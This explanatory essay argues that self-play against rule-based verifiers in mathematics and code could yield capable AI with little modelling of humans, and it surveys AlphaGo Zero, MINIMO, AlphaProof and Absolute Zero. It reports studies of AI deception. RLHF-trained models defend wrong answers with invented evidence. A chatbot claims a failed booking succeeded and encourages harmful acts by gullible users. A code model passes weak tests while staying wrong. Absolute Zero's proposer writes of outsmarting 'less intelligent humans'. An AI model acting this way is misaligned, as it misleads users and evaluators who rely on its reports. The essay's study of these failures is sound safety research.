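# Self-play on machine-checkable tasks as a route to capable AI without models of humans

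## What is the proposal, and where does it come from?

Some AI safety researchers argue that developers should advance AI first in fields where a program can check the answers, such as mathematics, programming and the formal parts of science. A system that learns to prove theorems, with a program checking every proof, has little need to learn about people, so it should be worse at manipulating them, and its training should give it less reason to try.

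Developers build most advanced AI systems by training a large language model, a neural network that predicts text, on an enormous body of human writing, and then adjusting it using people's judgements of its answers. Both steps give the system information about people, including what they believe, how they argue and what they like to hear. The proposal is to make AI as capable as possible without that information, at least for a while. A system that is very good at physics but ignorant of psychology might do some good before anyone builds one that is very good at both.

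### The terms

A *human model* is information inside an AI system that lets it predict what people believe, want, approve of or will do. A video site's recommendation system contains a small one, since it can predict which clip a viewer will click next. A system is *human-model-free* if its training leaves it with little or no such information, which is a matter of degree.

A *rule-based verifier* is a program that accepts or rejects an output by fixed rules, like a sudoku app that turns a row red when it holds two sevens. Other examples are proof checkers, which test every step of a mathematical proof, and programs that run code against a set of tests. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), such checks work in mathematics, code, formal logic, games with a clear winner, and factual questions that a database can settle. A *checkable domain* is a field in which a verifier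 can grade most of the work that matters. Creative writing and open-ended conversation are not checkable domains.

Reinforcement learning gives each of a system's outputs a numerical reward and adjusts the system so that high-reward outputs become more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward comes from a reward model, a second network trained on people's ratings to predict which answers people will prefer. *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on training open language models, replaced the reward model with a verifier, which checks whether an answer is correct, and introduced the name *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR). The reward is a fixed positive number α if the verifier accepts the answer and zero otherwise.

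The swap matters because a reward model is a human model in its own right, with no other job than to predict approval. A verifier contains nothing of the sort. (RLVR takes people out of the reward, though not out of the system: the language model that enters the training has usually read a great deal of human text already.)

In many versions of RLVR, the verifier compares each output with a reference answer, as *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes, so someone must supply problems with known answers. *Self-play* can also remove that need, because the system generates its own opponents or problems and learns from the outcomes. A chess player can do this alone by playing both sides, and the rules of the game decide who won. Self-play has spread from board games to language models. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) lists several recent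 methods, including Absolute Zero, in which a fixed check determines whether an attempt succeeded.

### Why a model of people might be dangerous

The idea of keeping an AI ignorant of minds is older than RLVR. *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, a website that explained concepts in AI alignment, describes an AI that is extremely good with material objects and technology but cannot model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. (A "genie" is an AI that carries out limited tasks on command, and the behaviourists were psychologists who avoided talk of inner mental life.) The hope was that this restriction would reduce several dangers at once, including the risk that the AI would deceive its own programmers. In a comment on the page, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that people would give up so much usefulness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine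 an AI that its makers could control only as long as it never thought about people. He thought such a system would have something deeply wrong with it that would probably cause trouble one way or another.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant made a much fuller case in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). They distinguish what people want on reflection from the procedures for finding that out, such as asking people whether they approve. Human models capture the procedures. An AI that optimises hard for approval may produce outputs that win approval and nothing else. This is an example of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops tracking its target once somebody optimises for the measure.

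In their main example, developers have built a general AI system and want it to design the mass transit network of a new city. They are fairly confident that the system is safe, but not certain, so they first run it in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, on data from an invented city and then from stranger invented cities. The designs look reasonable and come with metrics and arguments in their favour. Should the developers now build the real network?

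Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a design that convinces people is probably convincing because it is good, provided the system that produced it had no information about what people find convincing. If the system modelled its judges using a great deal of such information, the design may appeal to them for that reason instead.

Some made-up numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose a system produces 1,000 transit designs, of which 100 are good, and good designs always look good to the judges. If the system has no information about the judges, perhaps 5% of the 900 bad designs also look good by accident. The judges then approve 145 designs, of which 69% are good. If the system instead fits its designs to the judges' taste, so that half of the bad ones look good, the judges approve 550 designs, of which only 18% are good. The system is no worse at designing transit than before, but the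 judges' approval is now much weaker evidence that a design is good.

Kumar and Garrabrant call what the developers have lost an *independent audit*. In information-theoretic terms, human modelling raises the mutual information between the system's outputs and the judgement meant to test them, meaning that each reveals more about the other. They compare it to teaching to the test. An exam score is better evidence about a student who studied the subject than about one who studied past papers.

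Leaving out human models does not make the audit fully independent. Developers who spot a flawed design will reject it, alter the system and run it again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose flaws the developers miss. Kumar and Garrabrant accept this but think the pressure is weaker than it would be with a system that models its judges, because it acts only between versions. A system that models its judges can fit its work to them while producing it.

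Their other leading argument is about manipulation, which means changing what people believe or do by deceiving them or exploiting their weaknesses rather than giving them good reasons. A psychological model that helps a system work out what its users want would also help it predict which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space," they write. The first advanced system will probably differ somewhat from the one its designers intended, because of bugs or confusion, so the designers should want systems close to the intended one to be safe as well. If the intended system has an accurate model of people, some of the systems close to it would be dangerously manipulative.

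The same reasoning applies to simpler errors, such as a wrong plus or minus sign in a system's objective. A puzzle-solving system with this error fails at puzzles, but a system meant to satisfy human preferences could end up working against them. Kumar and Garrabrant add that a system with human values inside it gives blackmailers something to threaten, and that a detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer.

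Kumar and Garrabrant do not present these arguments as decisive, and they concede that it is unclear how to put a system without human models to good use. They also think human models are hard to keep out, since even an abstract puzzle carries some information about whoever composed it. Their recommendations are fairly modest. Researchers could promote lines of AI work that make advanced AI less likely to develop human models by default. For instance, an AI trained in a virtual world generated by a program seems much less likely to acquire them than one that learns from human text and video. Researchers could also put more effort into safety techniques that work without human models, such as containment and ways to measure side effects. Kumar and Garrabrant thought these techniques were neglected, because nearly all practical safety research at the time had human judgement built into its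 basic setup.

### STEM AI

A year later, Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) included the proposal under the name *STEM AI*. Developers would train a neural network purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and would use transparency tools, which examine the network's internal workings, to make sure that it was not modelling anything else. The main benefit, which Hubinger took from Kumar and Garrabrant, was that a system without complex models of human behaviour would be much less able to trick people. Its value would come from solving problems like protein folding, which might be worth more than anything a general-purpose AI could offer. Hubinger also saw a serious limitation, which was that a system that must not model people cannot help to align other AI systems with them.

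STEM AI differs somewhat from self-play against a verifier. Hubinger defines STEM AI by its subject matter, which leaves room for a model that learns physics from textbooks full of traces of the people who wrote them, whereas self-play is defined by where the problems and feedback come from. Garrabrant connected the two in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, published in 2021. Asked how anyone would build an AI that does not model humans, Garrabrant pointed to programs that play Go, and thought it plausible that methods close to self-play could work for parts of physics or mathematics.

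In the same conversation Garrabrant, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made three claims. It may be possible to build a very capable system that only solves problems in physics and similar fields. Such a system may be safer than one that involves models of people. And it may be enough to "save the world", by which Garrabrant meant getting humanity past the dangers of advanced AI. Garrabrant gave the second claim a moderate probability and the third a small one, though not so small that researchers should ignore it, and argued that the possibility of all three being true deserved much more attention than it was getting. The proposal was meant to be temporary, because human values eventually have to shape the future, and a system with no information about those values cannot bring that about.

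Shah was somewhat more pessimistic about each part, "but not by much". They disagreed more about the alternative. Shah expected human oversight of AI systems to work reasonably well and wanted most of the effort to go there, whereas Garrabrant had little confidence in any plan and so wanted to keep several open. But they mostly agreed on the direction of AI development. Shah wrote in a summary of the conversation that it *is* worth pushing AI towards tasks that need little human modelling, such as physics and engineering, and away from those that need a lot, such as sales and marketing. Shah considered this more or less separate from technical safety research, since one can think STEM AI is a poor plan for making AI safe and still prefer investment in theorem provers to investment in automated salespeople.

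People who work on formal mathematics have since made a related argument. In TWIML AI's podcast episode *Autoformalization and Verifiable Superintelligence with Christian Szegedy* (2025), Szegedy, the chief scientist of Morph Labs, discussed how machine-checkable reasoning could make AI systems more robust and safer. Morph uses the phrase "trustless alignment" for the idea that if anyone can check every output independently, safety no longer depends on trusting the system that produced it. A newsletter, *May June 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI*, objected that this is boxing, which controls what passes between an AI and the world, whereas alignment would make such control unnecessary. Morph's argument supports much the same training as Garrabrant's, but it relies on the checker for safety and would apply just as well to a system that understood people perfectly.

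### Changing the order of inventions

Shah's preference for physics over marketing is an instance of *differential development*, which means changing the order in which technologies arrive so that protective or safer ones come before dangerous ones. An example is fitting cars with better brakes before bigger engines. The practice may be very old. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, traces it to the Mohists of ancient China, who taught threatened cities defensive warfare to make aggression impractical.

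The modern idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argued in *Existential Risks* (2002) that bans are a weak safeguard. If a technology is feasible and lucrative, somebody will probably develop it even if it is banned, and with something like a self-replicating weapon a single breach could be fatal. Governments and researchers have more influence over how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps over which comes first. Bostrom therefore proposed that they try to slow the dangerous ones and speed up the beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. For example, vaccines and antiviral drugs should come before new biological weapons, and defences against hostile nanotechnology should come before the nanotechnology itself. He considered developments that help attackers and defenders equally to be neutral, unless a responsible country gets them first.

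Bostrom at the time counted superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, which is odd given how AI safety researchers now use the idea. He reasoned that people would have to face its dangers eventually anyway, and that in the meantime it could help with everything else.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, turned the principle into a proposal for governments and research funders. Their model is climate policy, where support for low-emission technology has changed what gets built, and they name AI as a promising place to try the same thing. In a summary of the paper they sort technologies by their effect on risk. Some increase it. Safety technologies modify a risky technology to make it less harmful, while defensive technologies leave it as it is and protect against it. Substitutes offer similar benefits with less risk. Human-model-free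 AI would be a substitute in this scheme, like the solar panel that takes the place of a coal plant, and any secure software or medicine it produced might count as defensive. The approach needs two things to work: somebody must be able to foresee what a technology will do, and somebody must be able to affect when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. (The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), keeps the idea under a new name.)

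### The argument in five premises

Together, these strands make an argument for advancing AI in checkable domains first. Most of its beginning comes from Kumar and Garrabrant, its middle comes from Garrabrant's conversation with Shah and from Hubinger's paper, and the rest comes from Bostrom's principle. The argument needs five premises.

1. *Rule-based rewards create no pressure to please or fool people.* A proof checker has no taste to flatter. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) puts the point without any hedging: "The model cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker."

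2. *Systems trained this way stay poor at modelling people.* They must not pick up much about people from their problems or from whatever they learned beforehand, and skill at reasoning about mathematics must not turn into skill at reasoning about minds.

3. *They can still become powerful enough to matter.* A champion Go program is human-model-free to a high degree, but nobody expects it to cure a disease or secure a power grid.

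4. *Advancing them does not bring dangerous general AI forward by as much.* Suppose extra effort brings powerful scientific systems two years closer. If it also brings general systems that understand people two years closer, the gap between the two is the same as before.

5. *What they produce makes the world safer.* Theorems, programs and materials can serve attackers as well as defenders, so the products have to help the defenders more, or else help directly with the problem of controlling AI.

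If either of the first two premises fails, the other still offers some protection. A system with a motive to fool people but hardly any information about them would do it badly, and one with plenty of information but no motive might leave people alone. The other three premises have no such backup. If the third fails, the effort does no harm but is beside the point, and if the fourth or fifth fails, it could leave the world worse off even if every system it produced were harmless.

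A sixth question, which bears on all the others, is whether such systems would be easier for people to oversee. Garrabrant hopes that an inspector could learn to recognise thoughts about people inside a system that should have none, which would be far easier than telling helpful thoughts about people from manipulative ones. If so, inspectors might discover a failure of premise 1 or 2 in time to act on it. But a system that has worked out for itself how to reason may do so in ways that no inspector can follow.

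## How does self-play against a verifier work, and how much about people does it take in?

Information about people can enter training through four channels. The *starting weights*, the numbers that define the neural network before a run begins, may come from earlier training on human text. People may choose the *tasks*. They write the *verifier*. And they may give *process feedback*, which is reward or correction for how the system reached its answer. For a child learning long division, these channels would be what she already knew, the exercises the teacher sets, the answer key, and the teacher's remarks on her working.

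Some channels carry much more information about people than others. Starting weights can hold what a network learned from billions of words, whereas a verifier returns only a yes or no for each attempt. Developers have also closed different channels in different systems, so "self-play" and "no human data" can mean quite different things.

### A game with fixed rules

The clearest example is AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind trained without any human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes the program. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began by imitating expert moves, but AlphaGo Zero started with random weights, so its first games were random.

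Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a probability p for each possible move and a value v, which estimates who will win. At first both are random. The program improves on them with a tree search, which tries out sequences of moves. It runs 1,600 simulations before each move. Each simulation follows promising moves from the current position until it reaches a position the search has not examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search passes the result back along the path.

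The search scores how promising each move is by adding a bonus to the average value of the positions the move has led to so far. The bonus is large if the network gives the move a high probability, and it shrinks each time the search tries the move. Early simulations therefore favor moves with high network probabilities, and later ones rely more on the average values.

By the end, the search has visited good moves more often than bad ones, and the visit counts give a new set of move probabilities, π. These are usually much better than p, because they come from looking ahead. The program picks its move using π, plays both sides to the end of the game, and scores the result by the rules. For each position, z is +1 if the player whose turn it was went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Training then adjusts the network's weights θ to reduce this loss:

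l = (z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

The term (z − v)² penalises wrong forecasts of the winner. If the network gave a position a value of 0.2 and the player went on to lose, the term is (−1 − 0.2)², or 1.44. The middle term gets smaller as the network's move probabilities approach those of the search. The last term penalises large weights to keep the network from memorising its games, and c sets the strength of that penalty. The improved network then makes the search stronger, which produces better games to learn from.

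After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, beat a later version, AlphaGo Master, by 89 games to 11. The match against Master is the better test of whether human data helps, because Master used the same algorithm and network design but started from human games and hand-made features.

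Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the same design to predict the moves of human experts. AlphaGo Zero's network had a poorer model of people, predicting the experts' moves less accurately, yet AlphaGo Zero was beating the human-trained network within a day of training. AlphaGo Zero also learned quite late to play ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early on.

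(It was not hopeless at predicting people. It rediscovered several of the standard corner sequences that professionals play, presumably because those sequences are good. Even a system with no information about people can predict them fairly well wherever they do what works.)

The paper lists the knowledge built into the program. The program had the rules, including which moves are legal and how to score a finished game. Its network matched the 19-by-19 grid of the board, and training relied on the fact that rotating or reflecting a Go position changes nothing important. The usual scoring rules assume that players stop only once the borders are clear. Random players don't, so training used a scoring method that can handle unfinished borders. None of this would help predict what a person believes or wants. The search provides a kind of process feedback by correcting every move, but the corrections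 come from the program's own simulations.

### Mathematics from axioms alone

Self-play in Go needs no outside source of tasks, because every game starts from an empty board. In mathematics, a proof checker can test a proof of a given statement, but something has to supply the statement. If people choose the statements, the training tasks reflect their interests.

*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes MINIMO, a system that picks its own problems. It starts with a randomly initialised language model and the axioms of one field of mathematics, written in a formal language called Peano. The model learns to pose conjectures and to guide the search for their proofs.

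A random language model produces gibberish, so the first difficulty is getting it to state anything at all. MINIMO uses *constrained decoding*. Each time the model has to produce the next piece of a statement, a separate program works out which pieces could legally follow, and the model chooses only among those. It is like a phone keyboard that hides every key that would break the grammar of the sentence. After "2 + 1 =", for instance, the next piece has to be part of a number. The program works out the options from the axioms and the rules of the formal language, so it needs no human examples. Every finished statement is well formed, though it may well be false. (If a statement runs past 150 tokens, the small units of text that language models produce, MINIMO throws it away. This happens less than 10% of the time.)

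MINIMO then looks for a proof with a tree search similar to AlphaGo Zero's. It proves only about 10 to 20% of its first conjectures, which would leave little to learn from, so it also uses *hindsight relabelling*. Suppose the model conjectures that 2 + 1 = 0. No proof exists, but while searching for one, MINIMO applies the axioms and proves that 2 + 1 = 3. It then relabels that part of the search as a successful proof of 2 + 1 = 3 and trains on it.

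A single search can produce hundreds of true statements this way. MINIMO removes the irrelevant steps from their proofs and keeps only statements it has not proved before, since otherwise it would keep training on facts like 0 = 0.

The problems also have to get harder as the model improves. MINIMO measures the difficulty of a statement by the probability the current model assigns to its proof. The least probable tenth of proofs count as hard, the most probable half as trivial, and the rest as easy. The model learns to produce statements of a requested difficulty, and MINIMO requests hard ones. Because difficulty is measured against the current model, a problem that was hard two rounds ago may be trivial now.

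Poesia and colleagues ran five rounds of 200 conjectures each in three fields: propositional logic, which deals with words like "and", "not" and "if"; the arithmetic of natural numbers; and group theory, the study of reversible operations such as rotations. In all three, the conjectures became harder and the model became better at proving them. The longest proof grew from 4 steps to 9 in group theory, from 5 to 11 in logic, and from 4 to 7 in arithmetic. The average proof in group theory grew from 2.67 steps to 5. Without hindsight relabelling, the system gradually began to pose only easy problems.

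MINIMO was also tested on theorems written by people, which had played no part in its training: 35 from Stephen Kleene's textbook *Introduction to Metamathematics* and 10 from the Natural Number Game, which teaches people to write formal proofs. It proved more of them as training went on. Only the final version could prove that (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1 for all natural numbers, which requires induction on the right variable. These results are small, but they show that a system can learn to solve some problems that people care about without training on any of them.

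However, MINIMO cannot judge which theorems are interesting. It also cannot save a theorem and use it in later proofs, so it makes its problems harder mostly by making them longer. In group theory, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)² then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where e is the operation that changes nothing. This is true but uninteresting. Poesia and colleagues hope that a future version could build its own library of results and learn which ones are useful or interesting. Training it on theorems that mathematicians have found interesting would be quicker, but would also give it information about people, which MINIMO takes in almost none of now.

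People currently contribute the axioms, the formal language and the settings of the training loop. It would be hard to learn anything about human psychology from these.

### Human problems in a formal language

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof is far more capable than MINIMO, and its training draws on human work throughout. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language with its own proof checker. It builds a proof out of tactics, short commands that each change what remains to be proved.

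AlphaProof first trained on about 300 billion tokens of public code and mathematical text, then on about 300,000 examples of single proof steps from Mathlib, a library of human-written Lean proofs. Reinforcement learning came next and required a great many problems. Few exist in Lean, so the researchers used a version of Google's Gemini language model to translate about 1 million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements, with many different translations of each problem.

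On 50 representative problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, the translator got 60% right. The errors did little harm, because a mistranslated problem is still a precise statement that AlphaProof can try to prove or disprove.

In the main phase of training, a scheduler assigns AlphaProof statements to prove or disprove, choosing between the two at random. It favours statements on which AlphaProof sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails. AlphaProof loses a point for every tactic it uses, so shorter proofs score better. Lean checks the result, and only successful proofs and disproofs enter the training data.

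A tenth of every AlphaProof training batch still consists of human proof steps from Mathlib. This works somewhat like process feedback, because it keeps pulling AlphaProof's way of proving things towards the way people do it, even though nobody comments on the steps it takes.

On the hardest problems, AlphaProof comes closer to self-play. Gemini writes hundreds of thousands of variants of the problem, such as simpler cases and generalisations, and AlphaProof trains on these and the original. This step also draws on human knowledge, since Gemini works from 791 example pairs that illustrate classic problem-solving advice, such as looking for an analogy.

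AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the five non-geometry problems at the 2024 Olympiad, including one that only five contestants solved. Experts first translated the problems into Lean by hand, and AlphaProof then took two to three days on each one it solved. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, a separate system that solved the geometry problem, together scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal.

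The code and mathematical text that AlphaProof learned to predict are a narrow part of human writing, and they probably contain much less persuasion and gossip than the web as a whole. But they include comments, explanations and worked solutions written for human readers, so the network has probably picked up something about how people reason and what they find clear. It may still contain this information even if it has little use for it when writing Lean.

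AlphaProof also depends on Gemini, a general-purpose model trained on a great deal of information about people. During reinforcement learning, it receives only Lean statements from Gemini, and these can carry little of that information. A developer who wanted an AI mathematician without a model of humans might therefore be able to keep a model like Gemini as a translator, but would have to do something about the 300 billion tokens.

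### Problems that a model writes for itself

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to do for language models what self-play had done for Go. In their system, the Absolute Zero Reasoner, a single language model writes small programming problems as the *proposer* and tries to solve them as the *solver*. The verifier is a Python interpreter, a program that runs Python code.

Every problem consists of a program, an input and an output. Take a program that reverses words, so that the input "pots" gives the output "stop". Hiding one of the three parts makes a task:

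- *Deduction*: the solver gets the program and "pots", and has to predict the output.
- *Abduction*: the solver gets the program and "stop", and has to find an input that produces it. If several inputs would work, any of them will do.
- *Induction*: the solver gets a few inputs with their outputs, along with a short message from the proposer, and has to write the program. The interpreter also tests this program on pairs that the solver has not received, so a program that merely lists the known answers will fail.

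For deduction and abduction, the proposer gets six of its earlier problems and an instruction to write something different. The interpreter runs the new program and rejects it if it crashes, uses a forbidden module or gives different outputs on two runs. For induction, the proposer takes an existing program and writes new inputs and the message. The solver then attempts the problems, the interpreter checks its answers, and the model learns from both roles.

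The proposer's reward depends on how well the solver does. The solver makes eight tries at a problem, and s is the share of them that succeed:

r_propose = 1 − s if s is between 0 and 1, and 0 if s is exactly 0 or 1

If the solver succeeds in 2 of its 8 tries, s is 0.25 and the proposer's reward is 0.75. If it succeeds in 7, the reward is only 0.125. The reward is zero if the solver succeeds in none or all of its tries, because it learns little from problems that are far too hard or too easy. The highest possible reward is 0.875, for a problem the solver gets right exactly once.

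The full objective adds the two roles together:

J(θ) = E[ r_propose(τ) + λ · E[ r_solve(y, y*) ] ]

Training looks for the weights θ that make J as large as possible. Here τ is the proposed problem, y is the solver's answer and y* is the correct one. E stands for an average, taken over many problems and many answers, and λ sets how much solving counts compared with proposing. The solver's basic reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. (In the actual runs, a wrong answer costs half a point and a badly formatted one a full point.)

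Zhao and colleagues describe this as training with "zero data". The only example problem they supplied was a program that returns its input unchanged. Even so, their best 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.8 points higher on coding and mathematics tests than the best comparable model trained on problems that people had selected, even though its own training contained no mathematics problems. So human-chosen tasks may be quite easy to do without, at least at this scale.

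"Zero data" refers only to the training tasks, however. The Absolute Zero models started as versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, language models that had already been trained on an enormous amount of human text. The gains depended heavily on the starting model. The same training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model by 10.2 points, but that of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by only 3.2. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go from scratch, these models seem to build on abilities they already had.

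People also wrote the proposer's instructions, which explain that the problem will go to a "test subject" and is meant to be an IQ test.

The model may even get some practice at writing for a reader. Zhao and colleagues deleted the comments from the proposed programs to make the problems harder, and performance dropped significantly. They suggest that the comments had given the solver hints, without which some problems were impossible. If so, the proposer was earning its reward partly by judging what the solver could work out with hints. But the solver was the same model in another role, so this is still far from learning about people.

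### The "uh-oh moment"

At step 132 of training, the Llama version was planning a new problem as the proposer. It wrote that the function should be "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted", to keep machine learning models guessing, and that the aim was to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues called this the "uh-oh moment" and concluded that a system like theirs still needs oversight, even if it no longer needs people to supply its problems.

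The model's instructions help explain the passage. The researchers had told it to write a hard problem as an IQ test for a test subject, and the reward favoured problems that the solver usually failed. The model was trained on a lot of human text, which probably included many stories about battles of wits between people and machines, so it is not very surprising that it described its assignment as such a battle.

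The idea of humans, and of outsmarting them, must have come from the starting weights, and the example shows that it was still there after 132 steps of self-play. AlphaGo Zero trained only to beat its opponents, but it had nothing from which to form the idea of a less intelligent human.

One passage cannot show that the model had a lasting aim of outsmarting people, that it would have acted on one, or that self-play caused the passage. To test whether self-play was the cause, researchers could give the original Llama model the same instructions and count how often it writes such things. They could also remove the test subject and the IQ test from the instructions and see whether the remarks stop. Zhao and colleagues report several worrying passages from the Llama version and describe them as occasional, but that frequency is hard to interpret without a comparison.

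### How the four systems compare

| System | Starting weights | Tasks | Verifier | Process feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (2017) | Random | Games of Go against itself | The rules of Go | From its own tree search |
| MINIMO (2024) | Random | Its own conjectures, from axioms that people chose | The Peano proof system | From its own proofs, including relabelled ones |
| AlphaProof (2025) | Trained on code, mathematical text and human proof steps | About 1 million human problems, which Gemini translated into Lean, plus variants by Gemini | Lean | From its own proofs, with human steps in a tenth of each batch |
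| Absolute Zero (2025) | Language models trained on human text | Its own programs, following human instructions | A Python interpreter | None, apart from penalties for bad formatting |

In all four systems, the verifier adds very little information about people. The systems differ mainly in how much of it their starting weights contain. People have less influence over the choice of tasks in Absolute Zero than in AlphaProof, but Absolute Zero almost certainly contains more information about them because it starts from a general language model. Starting from random weights avoids this, but of the two systems that did so, one plays a board game and the other proves elementary theorems. How far that approach can go is an open question.

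### Traces of the designers

Some commenters on Kumar and Garrabrant's essay thought that the traces people leave in abstract problems were a much bigger difficulty than the essay allowed. One argued that practically every useful way of dividing up the world is implicitly human. For example, an AI meant to avoid side effects has to distinguish changes that matter, such as a broken vase, from changes that don't, such as a slight movement of the air, and that distinction depends on what people value. The commenter suggested that quantum field theory might be the only knowledge free of human influence by this standard, but was unsure even about that. Another commenter pointed out that people are bad at noticing their own assumptions, so developers who think they have removed every trace of humanity from a system are probably mistaken.

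Human choices shape even those of the four systems that take in the least about people. People invented Go and chose the size of its board. Mathematicians settled on the axioms in MINIMO because they found them useful. Python's design reflects many decisions about what human programmers find easy to read.

The reply, in the same discussion, was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards, such as an AI that can work out how to manipulate its operators, and not to achieve purity for its own sake. If a definition of "human-independent" implies that only fundamental physics is safe, the definition is bad, and a better one should be worked out from the hazards.

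The first commenter was not fully convinced, and replied that the harder developers try to avoid human models, the less practical their systems become, and that better definitions cannot remove this trade-off. A proposal from a later online discussion illustrates the problem. It would restrict an AI's training to inputs that would be just as likely in another universe, with different physics, where octopus-like minds had built the AI. Some of MINIMO's arithmetic might pass this test. But a critic observed that a system meant to design better computer chips needs to know how existing chip factories work, and the test would exclude that information because the octopus-like minds would have different factories.

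The commenter also worried that pushing hard to reduce the total amount of human modelling might produce systems that still do some of it in ways that are harder to see. That would make it harder to inspect systems for thoughts about people, as Garrabrant hopes to do.

Still, the reply seems right about traces like the size of a Go board, since knowing that people like 19-by-19 boards would be little help in manipulating them. AlphaProof is a harder case, because explanations written for human readers might help a manipulator a little. The reply doesn't work for Absolute Zero, which starts from a general language model that could probably give decent advice on persuading a colleague even before self-play begins.

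## Does a rule-based reward remove the incentive to deceive?

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey of the field, separates three causes of deception: an incentive, a capability, and a situation that triggers it. The first premise, that a system gains nothing by pleasing or fooling people if fixed rules decide its reward, concerns only the incentive. It applies whether or not training also makes the system better at influencing people. Such a system might be able to advise someone on persuading a colleague and still have no reason to mislead anyone itself.

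The survey's definition of deception suits machines because it doesn't require intent. Roughly, a system deceives if its output gives someone a false belief, the person acts on that belief, and the system benefits, which during training means it receives reward.

### What training on approval teaches

The case for rule-based rewards rests partly on evidence of what models learn when they are trained for human approval. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training on human feedback makes a model more correct or only more convincing. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained on people's judgements of such arguments. The researchers then paid 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide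 within three minutes which answer was right.

The training hardly improved the model's choices, but people approved of them more often. When the model was wrong, evaluators now accepted its answer 65% of the time, up from 41%. With a second reward model, built from ratings on the public website Chatbot Arena, the rate rose from 47% to 70%. The original model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained model, though nobody had told it to mislead anyone, argued consistently for its wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence, such as statistics.

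Training a chatbot on user feedback can teach it to deceive users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a small chatbot that already had safety training and trained it further on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing users. In one setting, the user asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking tool failed. The user couldn't see the failure and reacted badly when told about an error, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had gone through.

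In another setting, users tell a chatbot therapist that they want to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and some of them reward encouragement. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their descriptions and encourage them, while it gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the difference.

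Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about bookings, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking, which is harder to spot. Mixing in ordinary safety training did not help much either.

Simulated users are a poor substitute for real ones, and the researchers told a language model to write profiles that made some of the simulated users gullible. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how often real chatbots do this, but it does show that a fairly simple training method can find the few users whose approval is easy to win.

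A later study suggests that the content of the reward matters more than whether reinforcement learning is used. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had models converse with a listener, for example as a seller persuading a buyer to view a house. Models trained on human feedback were deceptive at an average rate of 43%, though this doesn't show that the feedback caused the deception, since the models differ in other ways too. The researchers then trained a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward based on how far the listener's beliefs ended up from the facts. The resulting model deceived 77.6% less than other models trained to follow instructions.

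### Why a proof checker is different

One way to look for an incentive to deceive is to hold a system's output fixed and imagine changing what people believe about it. If the reward would change too, the system can get more reward by influencing those beliefs. Human ratings would change, but a proof checker returns the same result however many mathematicians find the proof convincing. A confident tone or an appealing but false explanation therefore adds nothing to a reward based on the checker.

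One version of Wen and colleagues' experiment supports this. They rewarded the model for actually being correct, which meant choosing the right answer to a reading question or, in a second task, writing a program that passed all the dataset's tests, about 34 per problem. The model became more correct, while people's approval rose only slightly or fell. It also misled them far less often than the models trained on the original rewards. On the reading questions, its explanations were generally unconvincing, presumably because it wasn't rewarded for improving them, and evaluators often said they were unsure.

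But in the programming half of the *original* experiment, the reward also came from a rule-based verifier, though a poor one. Wen and colleagues had noticed that people who check code write only a few simple tests, 2.4 on average, so their program rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

Ten students with programming experience then had ten minutes to judge each program. They accepted 30% of the wrong programs written before training and 48% of those written after. Some of the new programs passed every test a student wrote, even though they failed most of the tests in the dataset. The new programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students had to rely on their tests even more.

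Replacing people with a program was therefore not enough to remove the pressure to mislead, which depends mainly on how much of the task the verifier checks. The model learned to fool people when trained against two tests, but mostly did not when trained against 34. Wen and colleagues chose the two tests to resemble human checking, which helps explain why incorrect programs that passed them also fooled the students.

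### Bluffing under fixed rules
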